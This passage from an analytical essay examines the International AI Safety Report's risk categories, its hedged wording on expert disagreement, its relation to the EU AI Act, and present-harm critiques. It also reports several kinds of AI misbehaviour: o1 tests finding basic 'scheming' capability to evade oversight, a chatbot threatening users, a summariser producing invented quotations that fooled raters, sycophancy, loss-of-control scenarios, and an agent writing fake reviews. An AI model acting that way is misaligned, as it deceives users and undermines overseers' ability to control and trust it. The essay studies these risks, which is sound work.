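Several authors had published similar schemes before Bengio's team started work. In February 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published an essay on Lawfare that sorted AI risks into misuse, accidents and structure. They argued that people who think only about misuse and accidents focus on the last step before the harm, when someone abuses a system or the system goes wrong, and miss how a technology can change everyone's incentives. In one of their examples, if AI helped a country locate its rival's nuclear missiles, the rival might feel pressure to fire first, even though nobody had misused the AI and it had not failed.

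The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a survey by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside from the same year, sorted them into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. "Organizational risks" are accidents caused by careless or badly run institutions, and "rogue AIs" are systems that escape control. The two schemes classify the same dangers differently.

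| Danger | UK discussion paper, 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Interim Report, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Discriminatory output | Societal harms | Outside its subject | Malfunctions |
| AI that escapes control | A heading of its own | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions |
| Mass job losses | Societal harms | AI race | Systemic risks |
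| Developers neglecting safety to compete | Cross-cutting risk factor | AI race | Cross-cutting risk factor |

All of the schemes have a heading for deliberate harm. They differ most over AI that escapes human control. Both of the 2023 schemes gave it a main heading, while the report lists it as one of three malfunctions, alongside bias and factual errors. The UK paper had grouped bias with job losses as a harm to society, but the report treats it as a fault in a system.

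The strongest evidence that the Interim Report borrowed from the UK paper is their shared vocabulary. Both use "cross-cutting risk factors" for conditions that worsen several risks at once, and "dual use science risks" as the heading for biological weapons. The UK paper also separates people handing over decisions to AI from AI systems actively reducing human control, and the 2025 Report calls these "passive" and "active" loss of control. Bengio's writers almost certainly knew the UK paper, because their sponsor had published it for the same summit. The similar wording suggests that they worked with it in mind, although they rearranged its three headings.

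Mazeika contributed to both the report and the work by Hendrycks and his colleagues, and the Interim Report's acknowledgements give special thanks to Hendrycks. Both works also use the phrase "malicious use", but this is weak evidence of a link, since the phrase has been common since at least 2018, when it appeared in the title of a widely read report. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division is closest in structure to the one Bengio's team chose, with "accidents" for malfunctions and "structure" for systemic risks. But other schemes are much the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a survey of them, in which one scheme consists of bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI, and another of misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

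Bengio's team cite no source for the three categories where they introduce them, although they acknowledge smaller borrowings, such as the list of product failures. They may have adapted the categories from the UK paper, followed a division that was already common, or worked them out themselves by asking who intended what. The resemblances do not show which of these happened.

### Cases that fit badly

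Both editions list privacy under systemic risks but describe privacy harms as arising in at least two ways. A system may leak personal information from its training data or from what users have typed into it, or malicious actors may use AI to infer sensitive facts about a particular person from large amounts of data. By the sorting rule, the leak is a malfunction and the inference is malicious use. One incident can be both, as in research cited in the Interim Report in which users exploited a flaw in a model to extract training data with inputs designed for the purpose.

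Part of the privacy risk does belong under systemic risks, the category for the effects of widespread deployment. Developers train models on public data that contains personal information, often without the knowledge of the people it describes. The practice affects a large share of everyone who has ever appeared on the internet, even though no system has failed and the company does not mean to hurt anybody. The 2025 Report notes, however, that researchers had not found evidence of widespread privacy violations associated with general-purpose AI.

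Copyright raises a different difficulty, because training on protected works may be lawful. Developers have invoked the "fair use" exception in the United States, and others have challenged this in court. The EU has an exception for text and data mining, and Japan, Israel and Singapore have their own provisions. A company that copies millions of books does so intentionally, so the copying is not a malfunction, but the company does not intend harm in the way a fraudster does. If the model later reproduces a chapter word for word, that looks more like a leak.

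The report classes copyright as a systemic risk because of its wider effects. Authors may have less incentive to write, and data owners have begun to restrict access. Developers who fear lawsuits disclose less about their training data, which makes it harder for outside researchers to study safety. These effects come from the conduct of a whole industry rather than from a single user or faulty program.

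The 2025 Report classes bias as a malfunction, which seems to fit, since hardly anyone sets out to build a chatbot that discriminates. It defines bias as "systematic errors" that favour certain groups or worldviews, but an error implies a correct result, and people disagree about what that is. The report cites mathematical work suggesting that a system may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and acknowledges that it is unclear what a measurable end state would look like. Without an agreed standard, engineers cannot restore a system to working order. Bias can also become systemic. The Interim Report warns, in its entry on market concentration, that the biases of one dominant model could spread through every sector that relies on it. People who put present harms first also object that the word "malfunction" makes discrimination look like a technical fault.

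An agent that causes harm while following instructions is even harder to classify. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an AI agent to get as many good reviews as it can, and the agent writes hundreds of fake ones. The owner did not ask for fraud, but the agent did what he told it to do. Whether it malfunctioned depends on whose wishes count. The 2025 Report uses the term "misalignment" for an AI's tendency to act against human intentions or values, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If the owner is happy with the fake reviews, the agent acted against society's wishes but not against his.

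If the owner finds out about the fake reviews and lets the agent carry on, the same conduct becomes malicious use, even though the software has not changed. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, includes a warning that a user's intent is often difficult to discern and "may shift over time". An investigator may therefore not have the facts needed to sort a case by intent.

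The writers faced a similar problem with training. In one experiment they describe, people with too little time rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned from their ratings. Its summaries became more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations that the raters took for real ones. In a sense, the system did what its training rewarded. The writers treat this as a cause of misalignment called "goal misspecification", a mismatch between the objective a developer sets and the result the developer wants. They therefore judge a malfunction here by what the developer intended, not by what the training rewarded.

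Loss of control does not fit neatly into one category either. The International AI Safety Report distinguishes three ways it might happen, and the sorting rule would put each in a different category. An AI system might undermine human control although nobody wanted it to, which is a malfunction. Someone might build or instruct a system to resist interference, perhaps to cause harm, which is close to malicious use. Or people might gradually leave decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to check, under pressure from competitors who do the same. That would be a systemic risk, because no system fails and the harm comes from how a society uses the technology. Bengio's team put all three under malfunctions, but said that researchers had given most attention to the first.

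Other harms fall into different categories at different stages. A political operative may use AI to create a false news story that thousands of people then share in good faith. Much of the damage would come from people who intended none. The 2025 Report cites an experiment in which participants judged AI-generated fake news to be about 20% less accurate than fake news written by people, but shared both at about the same rate. If a few models dominate the market, an attack on one of them or a bug in it could stop hospitals and banks at the same time. The event would begin as malicious use or a malfunction and become systemic because so many institutions depended on the same product.

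The 2025 Report classifies one risk better than the Interim Report did. AI coding assistants can introduce security holes into software by mistake. The Interim Report lists this under cyber offence, among the malicious uses, because attackers could exploit the holes. The 2025 Report lists it under reliability issues and cites a 2022 study in which programmers who used AI wrote less secure code without realising it.

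Overlaps like these are common to all such schemes. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks found that many fit no single category. The report's three categories still work as chapter headings, as long as nobody uses them to decide what caused a particular accident. "Systemic risks" is the weakest of the three because it combines effects that depend on scale, such as job losses and electricity use, with privacy and copyright, parts of which would belong in the other categories if the writers had split them up.

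### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The phrase "systemic risk" is older than the debate about AI. In finance, it means the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. The report's entry on single points of failure comes closest to this meaning. In the Interim Report's example, several banks that rely on the same model could make similar decisions at the same time and destabilise a market.

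The 2025 Report and the EU AI Act differ on whether systemic risks come from the capabilities of individual models. The report quotes a definition of systemic risks as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

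The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Interim Report estimates that the largest training runs of 2023 used about five times as many. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its number of users and other criteria. Under the Act, then, a particular model can carry systemic risk. The report's use of the term hardly applies to individual models, because it refers to risk that comes from deployment across an economy.

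The European Commission published the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code, which is voluntary, to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of models with systemic risk as the Act defines it. Signatories must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. The report does not put any of the first four under "systemic risks".

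| Danger | Category in the 2025 Report | Treatment in the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Compulsory systemic risk |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use | Compulsory systemic risk |
| Manipulation of the public | Malicious use | Compulsory systemic risk |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Compulsory systemic risk |
| Copyright infringement | Systemic risks | Separate chapter, for general-purpose models in general |
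| Energy use | Systemic risks | Documentation duty for general-purpose models in general |
| Job losses | Systemic risks | No entry of its own |

xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, which covers systemic risk in the Act's sense. Bengio's team also count copyright infringement as a systemic risk, but xAI declined the chapter on copyright.

Bengio and his colleagues on the report knew about the mismatch, because they also helped draft the Code. Bengio chaired its working group on technical measures to reduce systemic risk, with Daniel Privitera, the report's lead writer, as a vice-chair. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to both editions, chaired another working group. The European Commission had named them in September 2024, while the 2025 Report was in preparation. They had to use the Act's definition in the Code but were free to choose another term in the report,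 where they kept the category from the Interim Report and opened its section with a note about the difference. Another name, such as "societal risks", would have avoided the problem, and they did not explain why they kept "systemic".

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and its timetable allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk, in the legal sense, must notify the Commission, test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission may demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

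A compliance officer who looked up "systemic risks" in the report would find material on employment, electricity and market concentration, but almost nothing on the four dangers that the Code obliges signatories to assess. The evidence on those dangers is in the chapters on malicious use and loss of control. Conversely, when an EU official says that a model "has systemic risk", a reader of the report may think of job losses, although the official may mean only that the model's training used more computation than the threshold.

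## How the report puts disagreement into words

The rules for the report forbade policy recommendations. The UK government's principles of February 2024 also required the writers to state clearly where experts agree and to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". Several contributors had taken sides in the argument they had to describe. The writers relied on a small set of phrases, such as "some experts" and "broad consensus".

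### Disputes over the text itself

The rules set out what happens when members of the Expert Advisory Panel disagree with what Bengio's team wrote. While the panel discusses the drafts, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring it to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

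The rules gave this option only to panel members. Writers and senior advisers who lost an argument over a sentence had only the report's general disclaimer.

Nobody but Bengio, the Chair, could force a change to the report, so its vaguer sentences cannot be the result of a veto. At the IPCC, by contrast, one delegation can hold up a sentence of a summary until its wording changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a similar body at the United Nations, where an advisory council could amend the text by a two-thirds majority on each change and dissenters could add notes. Bengio could still have chosen vague wording to please the panel, since the UK government had announced that it would work "to build a broad consensus", and a Chair with that aim has reason to prefer wording that everyone can accept.

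The Interim Report has a page headed "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, then at Science Foundation Ireland. In the first, he objected to the general tone as "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report called the future open, but thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook "no matter what steps are taken", which might weaken its effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess what generative AI does to the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also wanted future editions to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys a system, and called the absence of these assessments "a significant omission".

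The other 31 members have no notes. Some may have agreed with the text, while others, particularly serving officials, may have thought a public objection not worth the trouble. The notes are the only part of the Interim Report that gives the name and country of someone who disagrees.

The contents list of the 2025 Report shows no page for dissenting views. After the conclusion come the acronyms, the glossary, a guide to citing the report and the references. This does not prove that every panel member was content, because the rules also allow dissent in footnotes. However, the only footnotes in the executive summary direct readers to Bengio's note on o3.

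Some of the changes in 2025 would have suited Seoighe. The key findings now end by stating that "AI does not happen to us" and warning that uncertainty about the future can "evoke fatalism". A new passage near the front acknowledges that AI mostly helps people and organisations to be more effective. The contributors do not say whether his note prompted any of these changes. The writers again declined to comment on which regulatory policies might be appropriate.

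Neither foreword, nor Bengio's closing note of 2024, records how the panel settled particular disputes over wording. In the Interim Report, he thanked the panel members for comments that had "broadened and strengthened" it, but he did not mention any sentence that changed as a result. The UK government (2025) said only that the team had developed the full edition in line with the agreed rules.

### The phrases and how often they occur

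The report's simplest way of describing disagreement is to attribute views to groups without saying who belongs to them. In the summary of the Interim Report, "some experts" think a slowdown of progress is by far the most likely course, while "other experts" think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. This wording would be accurate whether one expert in ten expected a slowdown or nine in ten did. Readers also can't tell who employs these experts, which matters because, according to the Interim Report, 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities take jobs in industry.

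Readers can trace some of these people through the numbered references. The 2025 Report quotes "one founding figure in modern machine learning", who thinks that humanity should not resist being succeeded by AI, but gives his name only in the reference. In its section on loss of control, the Interim Report names only Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, none of whom lived to take part in the current dispute.

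The report conveys the balance of opinion better on jobs than on loss of control, where it doesn't indicate the size of any camp. "Many economists" expect modest effects on the whole economy over the next decade and "some" expect substantial ones within five to ten years, so the reader learns which camp is larger. The Interim Report also describes scenarios of a dramatic fall in the demand for labour as "relatively fringe" among economists.

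Claims of agreement mostly concern the present state of AI or the need for research. The Interim Report says "most experts agree" that general-purpose AI can write short programs and hold a conversation, and that it cannot reliably avoid false statements. The 2025 key findings say researchers have reached "broad consensus" that progress on a list of questions would be helpful, including how fast capabilities will advance and which levels of risk should trigger precautions, which does not imply agreement on the answers. In a passage on biology, the Interim Report also records agreement on a claim that nobody had tested, that AI able to interpret images and video would give better live help with laboratory work.

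A third way the report expresses disagreement is by giving a range. According to the 2025 key findings, future progress "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid", which rules out almost nothing except a complete halt. This replaced more informative wording in the Interim Report's highlights, which recorded that one camp thought a slowdown "by far most likely". The range is more useful in the 2025 Report's chapter on loss of control, which concludes that if progress is extremely rapid, it cannot be ruled out that AI will acquire the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years, and that if progress is slower, this is unlikely.

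In both editions, the contributors also say of themselves that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about capabilities, risks and ways of reducing those risks. They do not list the questions, so a reader knows that some of the 96 experts behind the 2025 Report reject parts of it but cannot tell which parts.

The rules also called for reasons, and here the International AI Safety Report is more helpful. It traces the dispute over the pace of progress to different views of "scaling", or training models with ever more data and computing power. Supporters can point out that scaling has often overcome the limitations of earlier systems. The January 2025 report estimated that, if trends continued, some models would use about 100 times as much training computation by the end of 2026 as the largest of 2023. Doubters thought that other faults would remain, such as unreliability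 in long tasks on a computer or in the physical world, and that removing them might take new research breakthroughs. This explanation helps readers know what to watch, since the doubters' case would be stronger if much larger models still failed at long tasks.

The explanation for disagreement about the risks themselves changed between the editions. The 2024 edition said that it often came from different expectations about "the steps society will take" to limit the risks, how well those steps would work, and how fast AI would advance. On that account, two people could agree on everything about the technology and still disagree about the risks because one trusted governments more. In the 2025 key findings, experts "interpret the existing evidence on these risks differently", and some think the risks are decades away while others expect harm on the scale of whole societies within a few years.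 This explanation no longer mentions expectations about society. It also comes close to restating the disagreement, since it doesn't explain why people read the same evidence differently.

The table gives counts for the two executive summaries, including their headings (pages 9 to 14 of the Interim Report and pages 15 to 24 of the 2025 Report). Phrases in quotation marks count only when they appear in exactly those words. A claim of consensus counts when the writers say that experts broadly agree on something, but not when they only hope for agreement or deny that it exists.

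| Device | Summary of May 2024 | Summary of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "some experts" | 4 | 1 |
| "experts disagree" | 2 | 3 |
| "debated among researchers" | 2 | 0 |
| "many economists" | 1 | 1 |
| Claims of consensus or broad agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Ranges from slow to extremely rapid progress | 1 | 2 |

The numbers are small, and the comparison is not exact, because the 2025 edition puts its key findings before the summary instead of inside it. Including those findings would raise the 2025 counts of consensus claims and ranges to three each and leave the count for "some experts" at one.

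The phrase "some experts" fell from four uses in 2024 to one in the 2025 summary. Two of the 2024 uses concerned the misuse of science, including biological weapons. By 2025 the writers had test results on that subject and reported those instead of people's worries. They replaced the third use, about the pace of progress, with a range, and the fourth, about loss of control, with a description of three camps. The one remaining use refers to people who expect the concentration of AI research in a few countries to add to global inequality.

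### Loss of control in 2024 and 2025

No risk in the report divides experts more than loss of control, and the writers reworded the entry on it considerably.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in the summary | "Potential future scenarios" in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI, even once the harm is clear | "Hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it |
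| Systems of the day | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | The same |
| Views reported in the summary | Some experts believe that work on autonomous AI could lead to loss of control; experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might occur and how hard it would be to mitigate | Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because of the severity |
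| Views reported in the chapter | Implausible, likely, or of low likelihood but high severity | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but high severity |
| Prospects for settling the question | "Difficult to resolve" | Research is "gradually advancing these debates" |

"Hypothetical" sounds more sceptical than "potential" because it can also describe something supposed only for the sake of argument, while a potential event is one that may happen. The Interim Report had already used the word in the body of the section, where it explained that the worst scenarios "remain hypothetical" because current systems did not exhibit them. The 2025 report moved it into the definition, where every reader of the summary would see it.

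The three camps had already appeared in the 2024 section, and the 2025 writers moved them into the summary. This helped both sides, because a minister who read only the summary would now learn that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely. The wording for the third camp changed from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". Most people would take a modest chance to be larger than a low one, but the writers attach no number to either word and do not explain the change. They may have thought that opinion had shifted, or that "low" made the camp sound more dismissive than it was.

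In the summary of the 2025 Report, experts differ about the likelihood of loss of control "within the next several years", but the box at the head of the chapter describes the same three camps without giving a period. Someone who thinks that AI will probably escape human control in the 2040s would be among those who find loss of control likely by the box's description, but perhaps among those who find it implausible by the summary's. The chapter cites no source for its sentence on the three camps, so a reader cannot check whose views it summarises or what period those views cover.

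The chapter limits the consensus about current systems to "active" loss of control, but the summary leaves out this limit. "Passive" loss of control, in which people gradually leave decisions to AI, depends less on what the system can do.

The chapters lay out the arguments more fully than the phrases suggest. The 2024 report cites mathematical work in which idealised agents that plan well enough would obstruct attempts to interfere with their goals. It adds that the result might not apply to real systems, because most of the studies assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. The 2025 chapter separates the question of whether future systems will be able to undermine control from the question of whether they would do so. On the first, it reports tests of OpenAI's o1 in which an outside research organisation found "the basic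 capabilities needed to do simple [...] scheming", meaning the pursuit of goals by evading oversight. On the second, it describes chatbots that have already behaved in ways nobody intended, including one that threatened its users, and leaves open whether such faults foreshadow worse ones.

The 2025 chapter opens by noting that some experts "give credence" to outcomes as severe as human extinction. The corresponding section of the 2024 report mentioned extinction only when quoting a statement signed by several hundred AI researchers, and it pointed out that the statement did not refer explicitly to loss of control. The section also compared AI that had escaped control with computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. Neither year's summary contains the word "extinction".

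The two editions also treat expert opinion slightly differently. The 2024 edition warned that scientists' opinions could stand in for evidence on this risk but "cannot replace" research, and that there was no agreed method for estimating its likelihood. The 2025 edition says, more hopefully, that research was advancing the debates, based on about seven months in which it saw only "modest" growth in the relevant capabilities.

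### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions while experts still disagree about the future of AI, a problem the 2025 report calls the "evidence dilemma". Because capabilities sometimes advance quickly and unexpectedly, officials will often have to weigh benefits and risks before much scientific evidence exists. Early measures may turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

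The argument depends on how quickly a danger develops. A government can respond to a slow-growing danger as the evidence comes in, but a sudden one leaves little time to respond, so preparation is worth more. The report gives the example of cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. It adds that while evidence is incomplete, officials cannot be sure whether a risk will emerge or already has.

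The report describes two approaches that "may reduce this dilemma". Some companies and governments commit in advance to particular precautions that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The second approach places more of the burden on developers, because under the first a release can go ahead until somebody finds signs of danger. The report does not say which is better, or whether governments should adopt either.

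The passage doesn't explicitly recommend anything, but it describes acting too early as wasting some effort and waiting too long as possibly making a risk impossible to reduce. Few officials would find those errors equally bad. A defender of the passage could answer that the errors really are unequal and that describing them evenly would be misleading. But the passage also leaves out some drawbacks of acting early, such as useful products that people would get later or not at all. This was hard to avoid because the benefits of AI were outside the report's scope.

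The dilemma also depends on the evidence being thin but growing. There is no dilemma for anyone who thinks the case for catastrophic risk is mere speculation, and so no grounds for action, or who thinks the case is already strong. The dilemma hardly arises for scams and biased output, which the same key findings describe as well established.

The Interim Report had come closer to choosing between acting early and waiting for more evidence. Its conclusion invoked the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off measures against serious harm. The principle favours acting early, at least for grave risks. The writers drew only a very general call to action from it, but this still went beyond describing the dilemma. The key findings, executive summary and introduction of the 2025 Report do not mention the principle. That is weak evidence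 that the writers changed their minds, because the Interim Report's summary had left it out too. Both introductions leave policymakers to decide how much "prudence and caution" to show when a risk is ambiguous.

### The IPCC's defined words

Sunak had presented the report as a counterpart to the IPCC's work, but it did not adopt the IPCC's best-known method for expressing uncertainty, which uses two scales with fixed terms. Confidence in a finding runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In 2013, the IPCC wrote that human influence was "extremely likely", defined as at least 95%, to have been the dominant cause of recent warming.

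The Interim Report uses the terms "likely", "low-likelihood" and "broad consensus", but its glossary doesn't define them, though it does define "risk". The report grades evidence informally, with expressions such as "relatively well-documented" for scams and "no strong evidence" for biological weapons. It marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see which research comes from an interested party.

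The International AI Safety Report makes part of the case for defined scales itself, in its discussion of nuclear power. It explains that some regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million, which lets a publicly accountable body set the acceptable level of risk in a way that outsiders can understand. Defined words would bring some of that clarity to the report. Officials could compare an entry on cyberattacks with one on job losses, and could see whether an assessment had changed from one edition to the next. The wording would have shifted from "low" to "modest" only if the estimate had changed. Experts who gave a probability would also have risked being wrong in a way that others could check, a risk they don't run when the report refers only to "some experts".

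The main argument against giving probabilities is that nobody had a sound basis for them. Climate scientists can test their physical models against long temperature records. For loss of control, the Interim Report found no agreed way of estimating the likelihood, and it described methods for quantifying AI risks in general as very immature. A probability would have looked like a measurement when it was an opinion. It might also have gone out of date within weeks, as many expectations did when OpenAI published the o3 results in December 2024.

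If a third of experts think an event implausible, a third think it likely and the rest put it somewhere in between, a single middle figure would hide their disagreement, which is the most important fact about the state of opinion. The 2025 summary shows that disagreement by describing three camps.

These objections apply more strongly to the likelihood scale than to the confidence scale, which IPCC authors can use where no probability is available. Bengio's writers could have graded each entry by the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Loss of control would presumably have been rated as having limited evidence and low agreement, and scams would have rated much higher on both. The drawback is that hurried readers may take "low confidence" in a claim about danger to mean that the danger is low.

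An easier remedy would have been to poll the contributors anonymously. The Interim Report lists Delphi studies, which combine the forecasts of a group of experts, among the established ways of assessing risk, and Bengio had 75 experts to ask in 2024 and 96 a few months later. A poll would have shown readers how many people "some" meant, by counting how many contributors held each view on loss of control and over what period. Its obvious weakness is that governments and Bengio had picked the contributors, who were not drawn as a sample of the field. Newspapers would also probably have led with the result.

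## The objection from those who put present harms first

Much of what present-harm critics have published concerns the AI safety summits, or the whole idea of "AI safety", and does not mention Bengio's report. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), who study international governance, criticised its scope directly in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, published on 27 August. They praised the Interim Report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI, but said it dealt with "only a small slice of AI" and left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which were already affecting whole societies. They also noted that only a few dozen countries had taken part, most of them rich, that the UK had set the procedures alone, and that the report's writers had relied on published sources, with no way of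 receiving views from the public.

The paper's 24 authors were not hostile to the project, and some of them worked on it. Kwan Yee Ng wrote for both editions of the report, and Claire Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, is listed in the secretariat of the 2025 Report. The authors called the limits "inevitable compromises" for something so new and urgent. They also complained that the report ignored the benefits of AI, which present-harm critics do not usually complain about.

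Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the Expert Advisory Panel, raised another direct objection in the Interim Report itself, where his second note is about the missing human rights assessments. Other critics were writing about the Bletchley summit, the field of AI safety, or the preliminary report that a separate UN scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, released in July 2026. Their arguments apply to the International AI Safety Report only where it has the same fault.

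### Harm from systems outside the scope

Software built for a single task has caused much of the documented harm from AI. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a scoring model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over this in January 2021. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after a face recognition program matched his driving licence photo to a poor image of the thief. Neither program was general-purpose AI, so both fall outside the report's subject.

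Chatham House's commentary *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023), published six months before the Interim Report, raises a similar worry about the Bletchley summit. It points out that AI used in criminal justice learns from records that reflect gendered and racial patterns of imprisonment.

Bengio's writers acknowledged in the introduction to the Interim Report that narrow AI can pose "significant risks" in medicine, advertising and banking, and listed biased hiring, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations as possible results. They added that they had used evidence about narrow systems throughout. They left narrow AI out mainly because researchers understood its risks better. That is a good reason if governments have the older systems under control, but the Dutch government evidently did not. The writers could point to other forums for military uses,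 but they named no body reviewing the evidence on hiring, welfare or policing software.

The new title in 2025 made this objection stronger. The phrase "Safety of Advanced AI" in the earlier title suggested that the report did not cover all AI. An official who now reads the "International AI Safety Report" may conclude that the experts left out welfare software because they thought its dangers were too small. The summary of the 2025 Report partly guards against this with a sentence reminding policymakers that other types of AI have different risks and benefits.

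Pouget and colleagues thought that limiting the report to advanced AI might look like a decision to put its risks first worldwide, and so frustrate countries that worried more about missing out on the technology. But a wider report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and the UK and the United States might object that it diluted the discussion of risk. They therefore recommended a broad report that the UN would produce slowly with its member states, and a separate annual one by independent scientists that would still cover only advanced AI. A critic who puts present harms first could reply that this arrangement left the harms of narrow AI until last, since the UN panel's preliminary report came out more than two years after Bengio's interim one.

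The gap between the report's scope and these present harms is also narrowing slightly, without any change to the definition. The International AI Safety Report 2025 noted that companies were increasingly deploying general-purpose AI in healthcare and workplace monitoring. When an organisation replaces an older scoring program with a system built on a chatbot, the decisions that system makes come within the report's scope.

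### Discrimination as a malfunction

A malfunction is a departure from how a product should work, and the natural response is to repair the product. Present-harm critics object to treating discrimination as a malfunction because it often results from deliberate choices, such as what data to collect, what to predict, and whom to use the system on.

A medical case shows what they mean. In 2019 a team led by Ziad Obermeyer studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its makers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The fault was in the decision to predict cost, not in a bug in the program.

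Salvaggio (2026) made this argument about the UN panel's report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel had listed bias alongside AI-initiated deception, sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of flattering its user) and loss of control as ways that AI behaviour "diverges from human goals and values". Salvaggio replied that chatbots did not develop sycophancy by themselves. Companies strengthened it by training their models on people's ratings, he argued, and executives released the models because their business depended on keeping users engaged. He likewise traced bias to training data that records a history of discrimination.

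The International AI Safety Report groups bias similarly, listing it between reliability issues and loss of control, so Salvaggio's objection to the grouping applies there too. The objection applies less well to the report's definition of malfunctions as harms that users did not intend, which leaves open whether the developer was careless or knew about the problem and released the product anyway.

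The text supports both sides. The summary of the 2025 Report says AI systems "amplify social and political biases", which implies that the bias starts in society. It lists unequal allocation of resources and "systematic neglect" of some groups among the consequences. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes a passage from the same edition that calls a "holistic and participatory approach" essential to reducing bias. The Interim Report's section on fairness goes further, acknowledging that no system can represent the values of everyone in a society where people disagree, and that inviting more people to take part does not always give them a meaningful say.

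Critics who put present harms first could also quote that section's advice on choosing between fairness and other aims, such as accuracy. It recommended measures "comprehensible to important technologists", who could then make well-informed decisions for the systems to enforce. The sentence doesn't mention the people affected by those decisions.

Chinasa Okolo, then at the Brookings Institution, contributed analysis to the Interim Report on bias and on languages and cultures that AI represents badly. On 10 September 2024 she published *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* under her own name. Okolo (2024) gave much the same technical explanation of bias as the Interim Report, that data about some groups is scarce or reflects existing prejudice. She also attributed bias to the dominance of a few companies, mostly American, in AI development, a cause that the Interim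 Report's summary leaves out of its entry on bias. Because of this dominance, she wrote, systems used worldwide will probably reflect the "values, cultures, and goals" of Western countries and their large corporations.

Moving bias to another category would not have solved the problem, because bias is rarely malicious and a single biased system can harm people without being widely adopted. Renaming the malfunctions category to something like "unintended harms" would have answered much of the objection, although that name would still not cover cases in which a company knows about the bias and accepts it.

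### Systemic harms and who causes them

The critics also object to grammar that leaves out who is responsible, because readers then cannot tell whom to hold to account, and the harm starts to look like something no one caused.

The summary of the 2025 Report largely bears this out. The entries on malicious use repeatedly name culprits, including "malicious actors" and "state-sponsored actors". Companies act in only two of the six entries on systemic risks, dominating the market in one and sharing less information about their data in the other. The entry on jobs describes AI's potential to automate tasks and the possibility that people could lose their work, but not employers' decisions to replace them. The entry on the environment attributes increased consumption of energy, water and raw materials to "growing compute use", without mentioning anyone who builds data centres.

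Salvaggio calls this way of writing "the system from nowhere". In his view, the UN panel treated language models as independent operators, cut off from the people who build and sell them. He also thinks Bengio's concern about extinction helps to explain this wording, because it directs attention to what a system might do and away from who designed it. This is a guess about motive, and it fits the International AI Safety Report poorly. The report lists loss of control, the risk closest to that concern, as a malfunction. The sentences that name no one responsible are mostly about jobs, energy and privacy, where fear of rogue AI has little to do with the wording.

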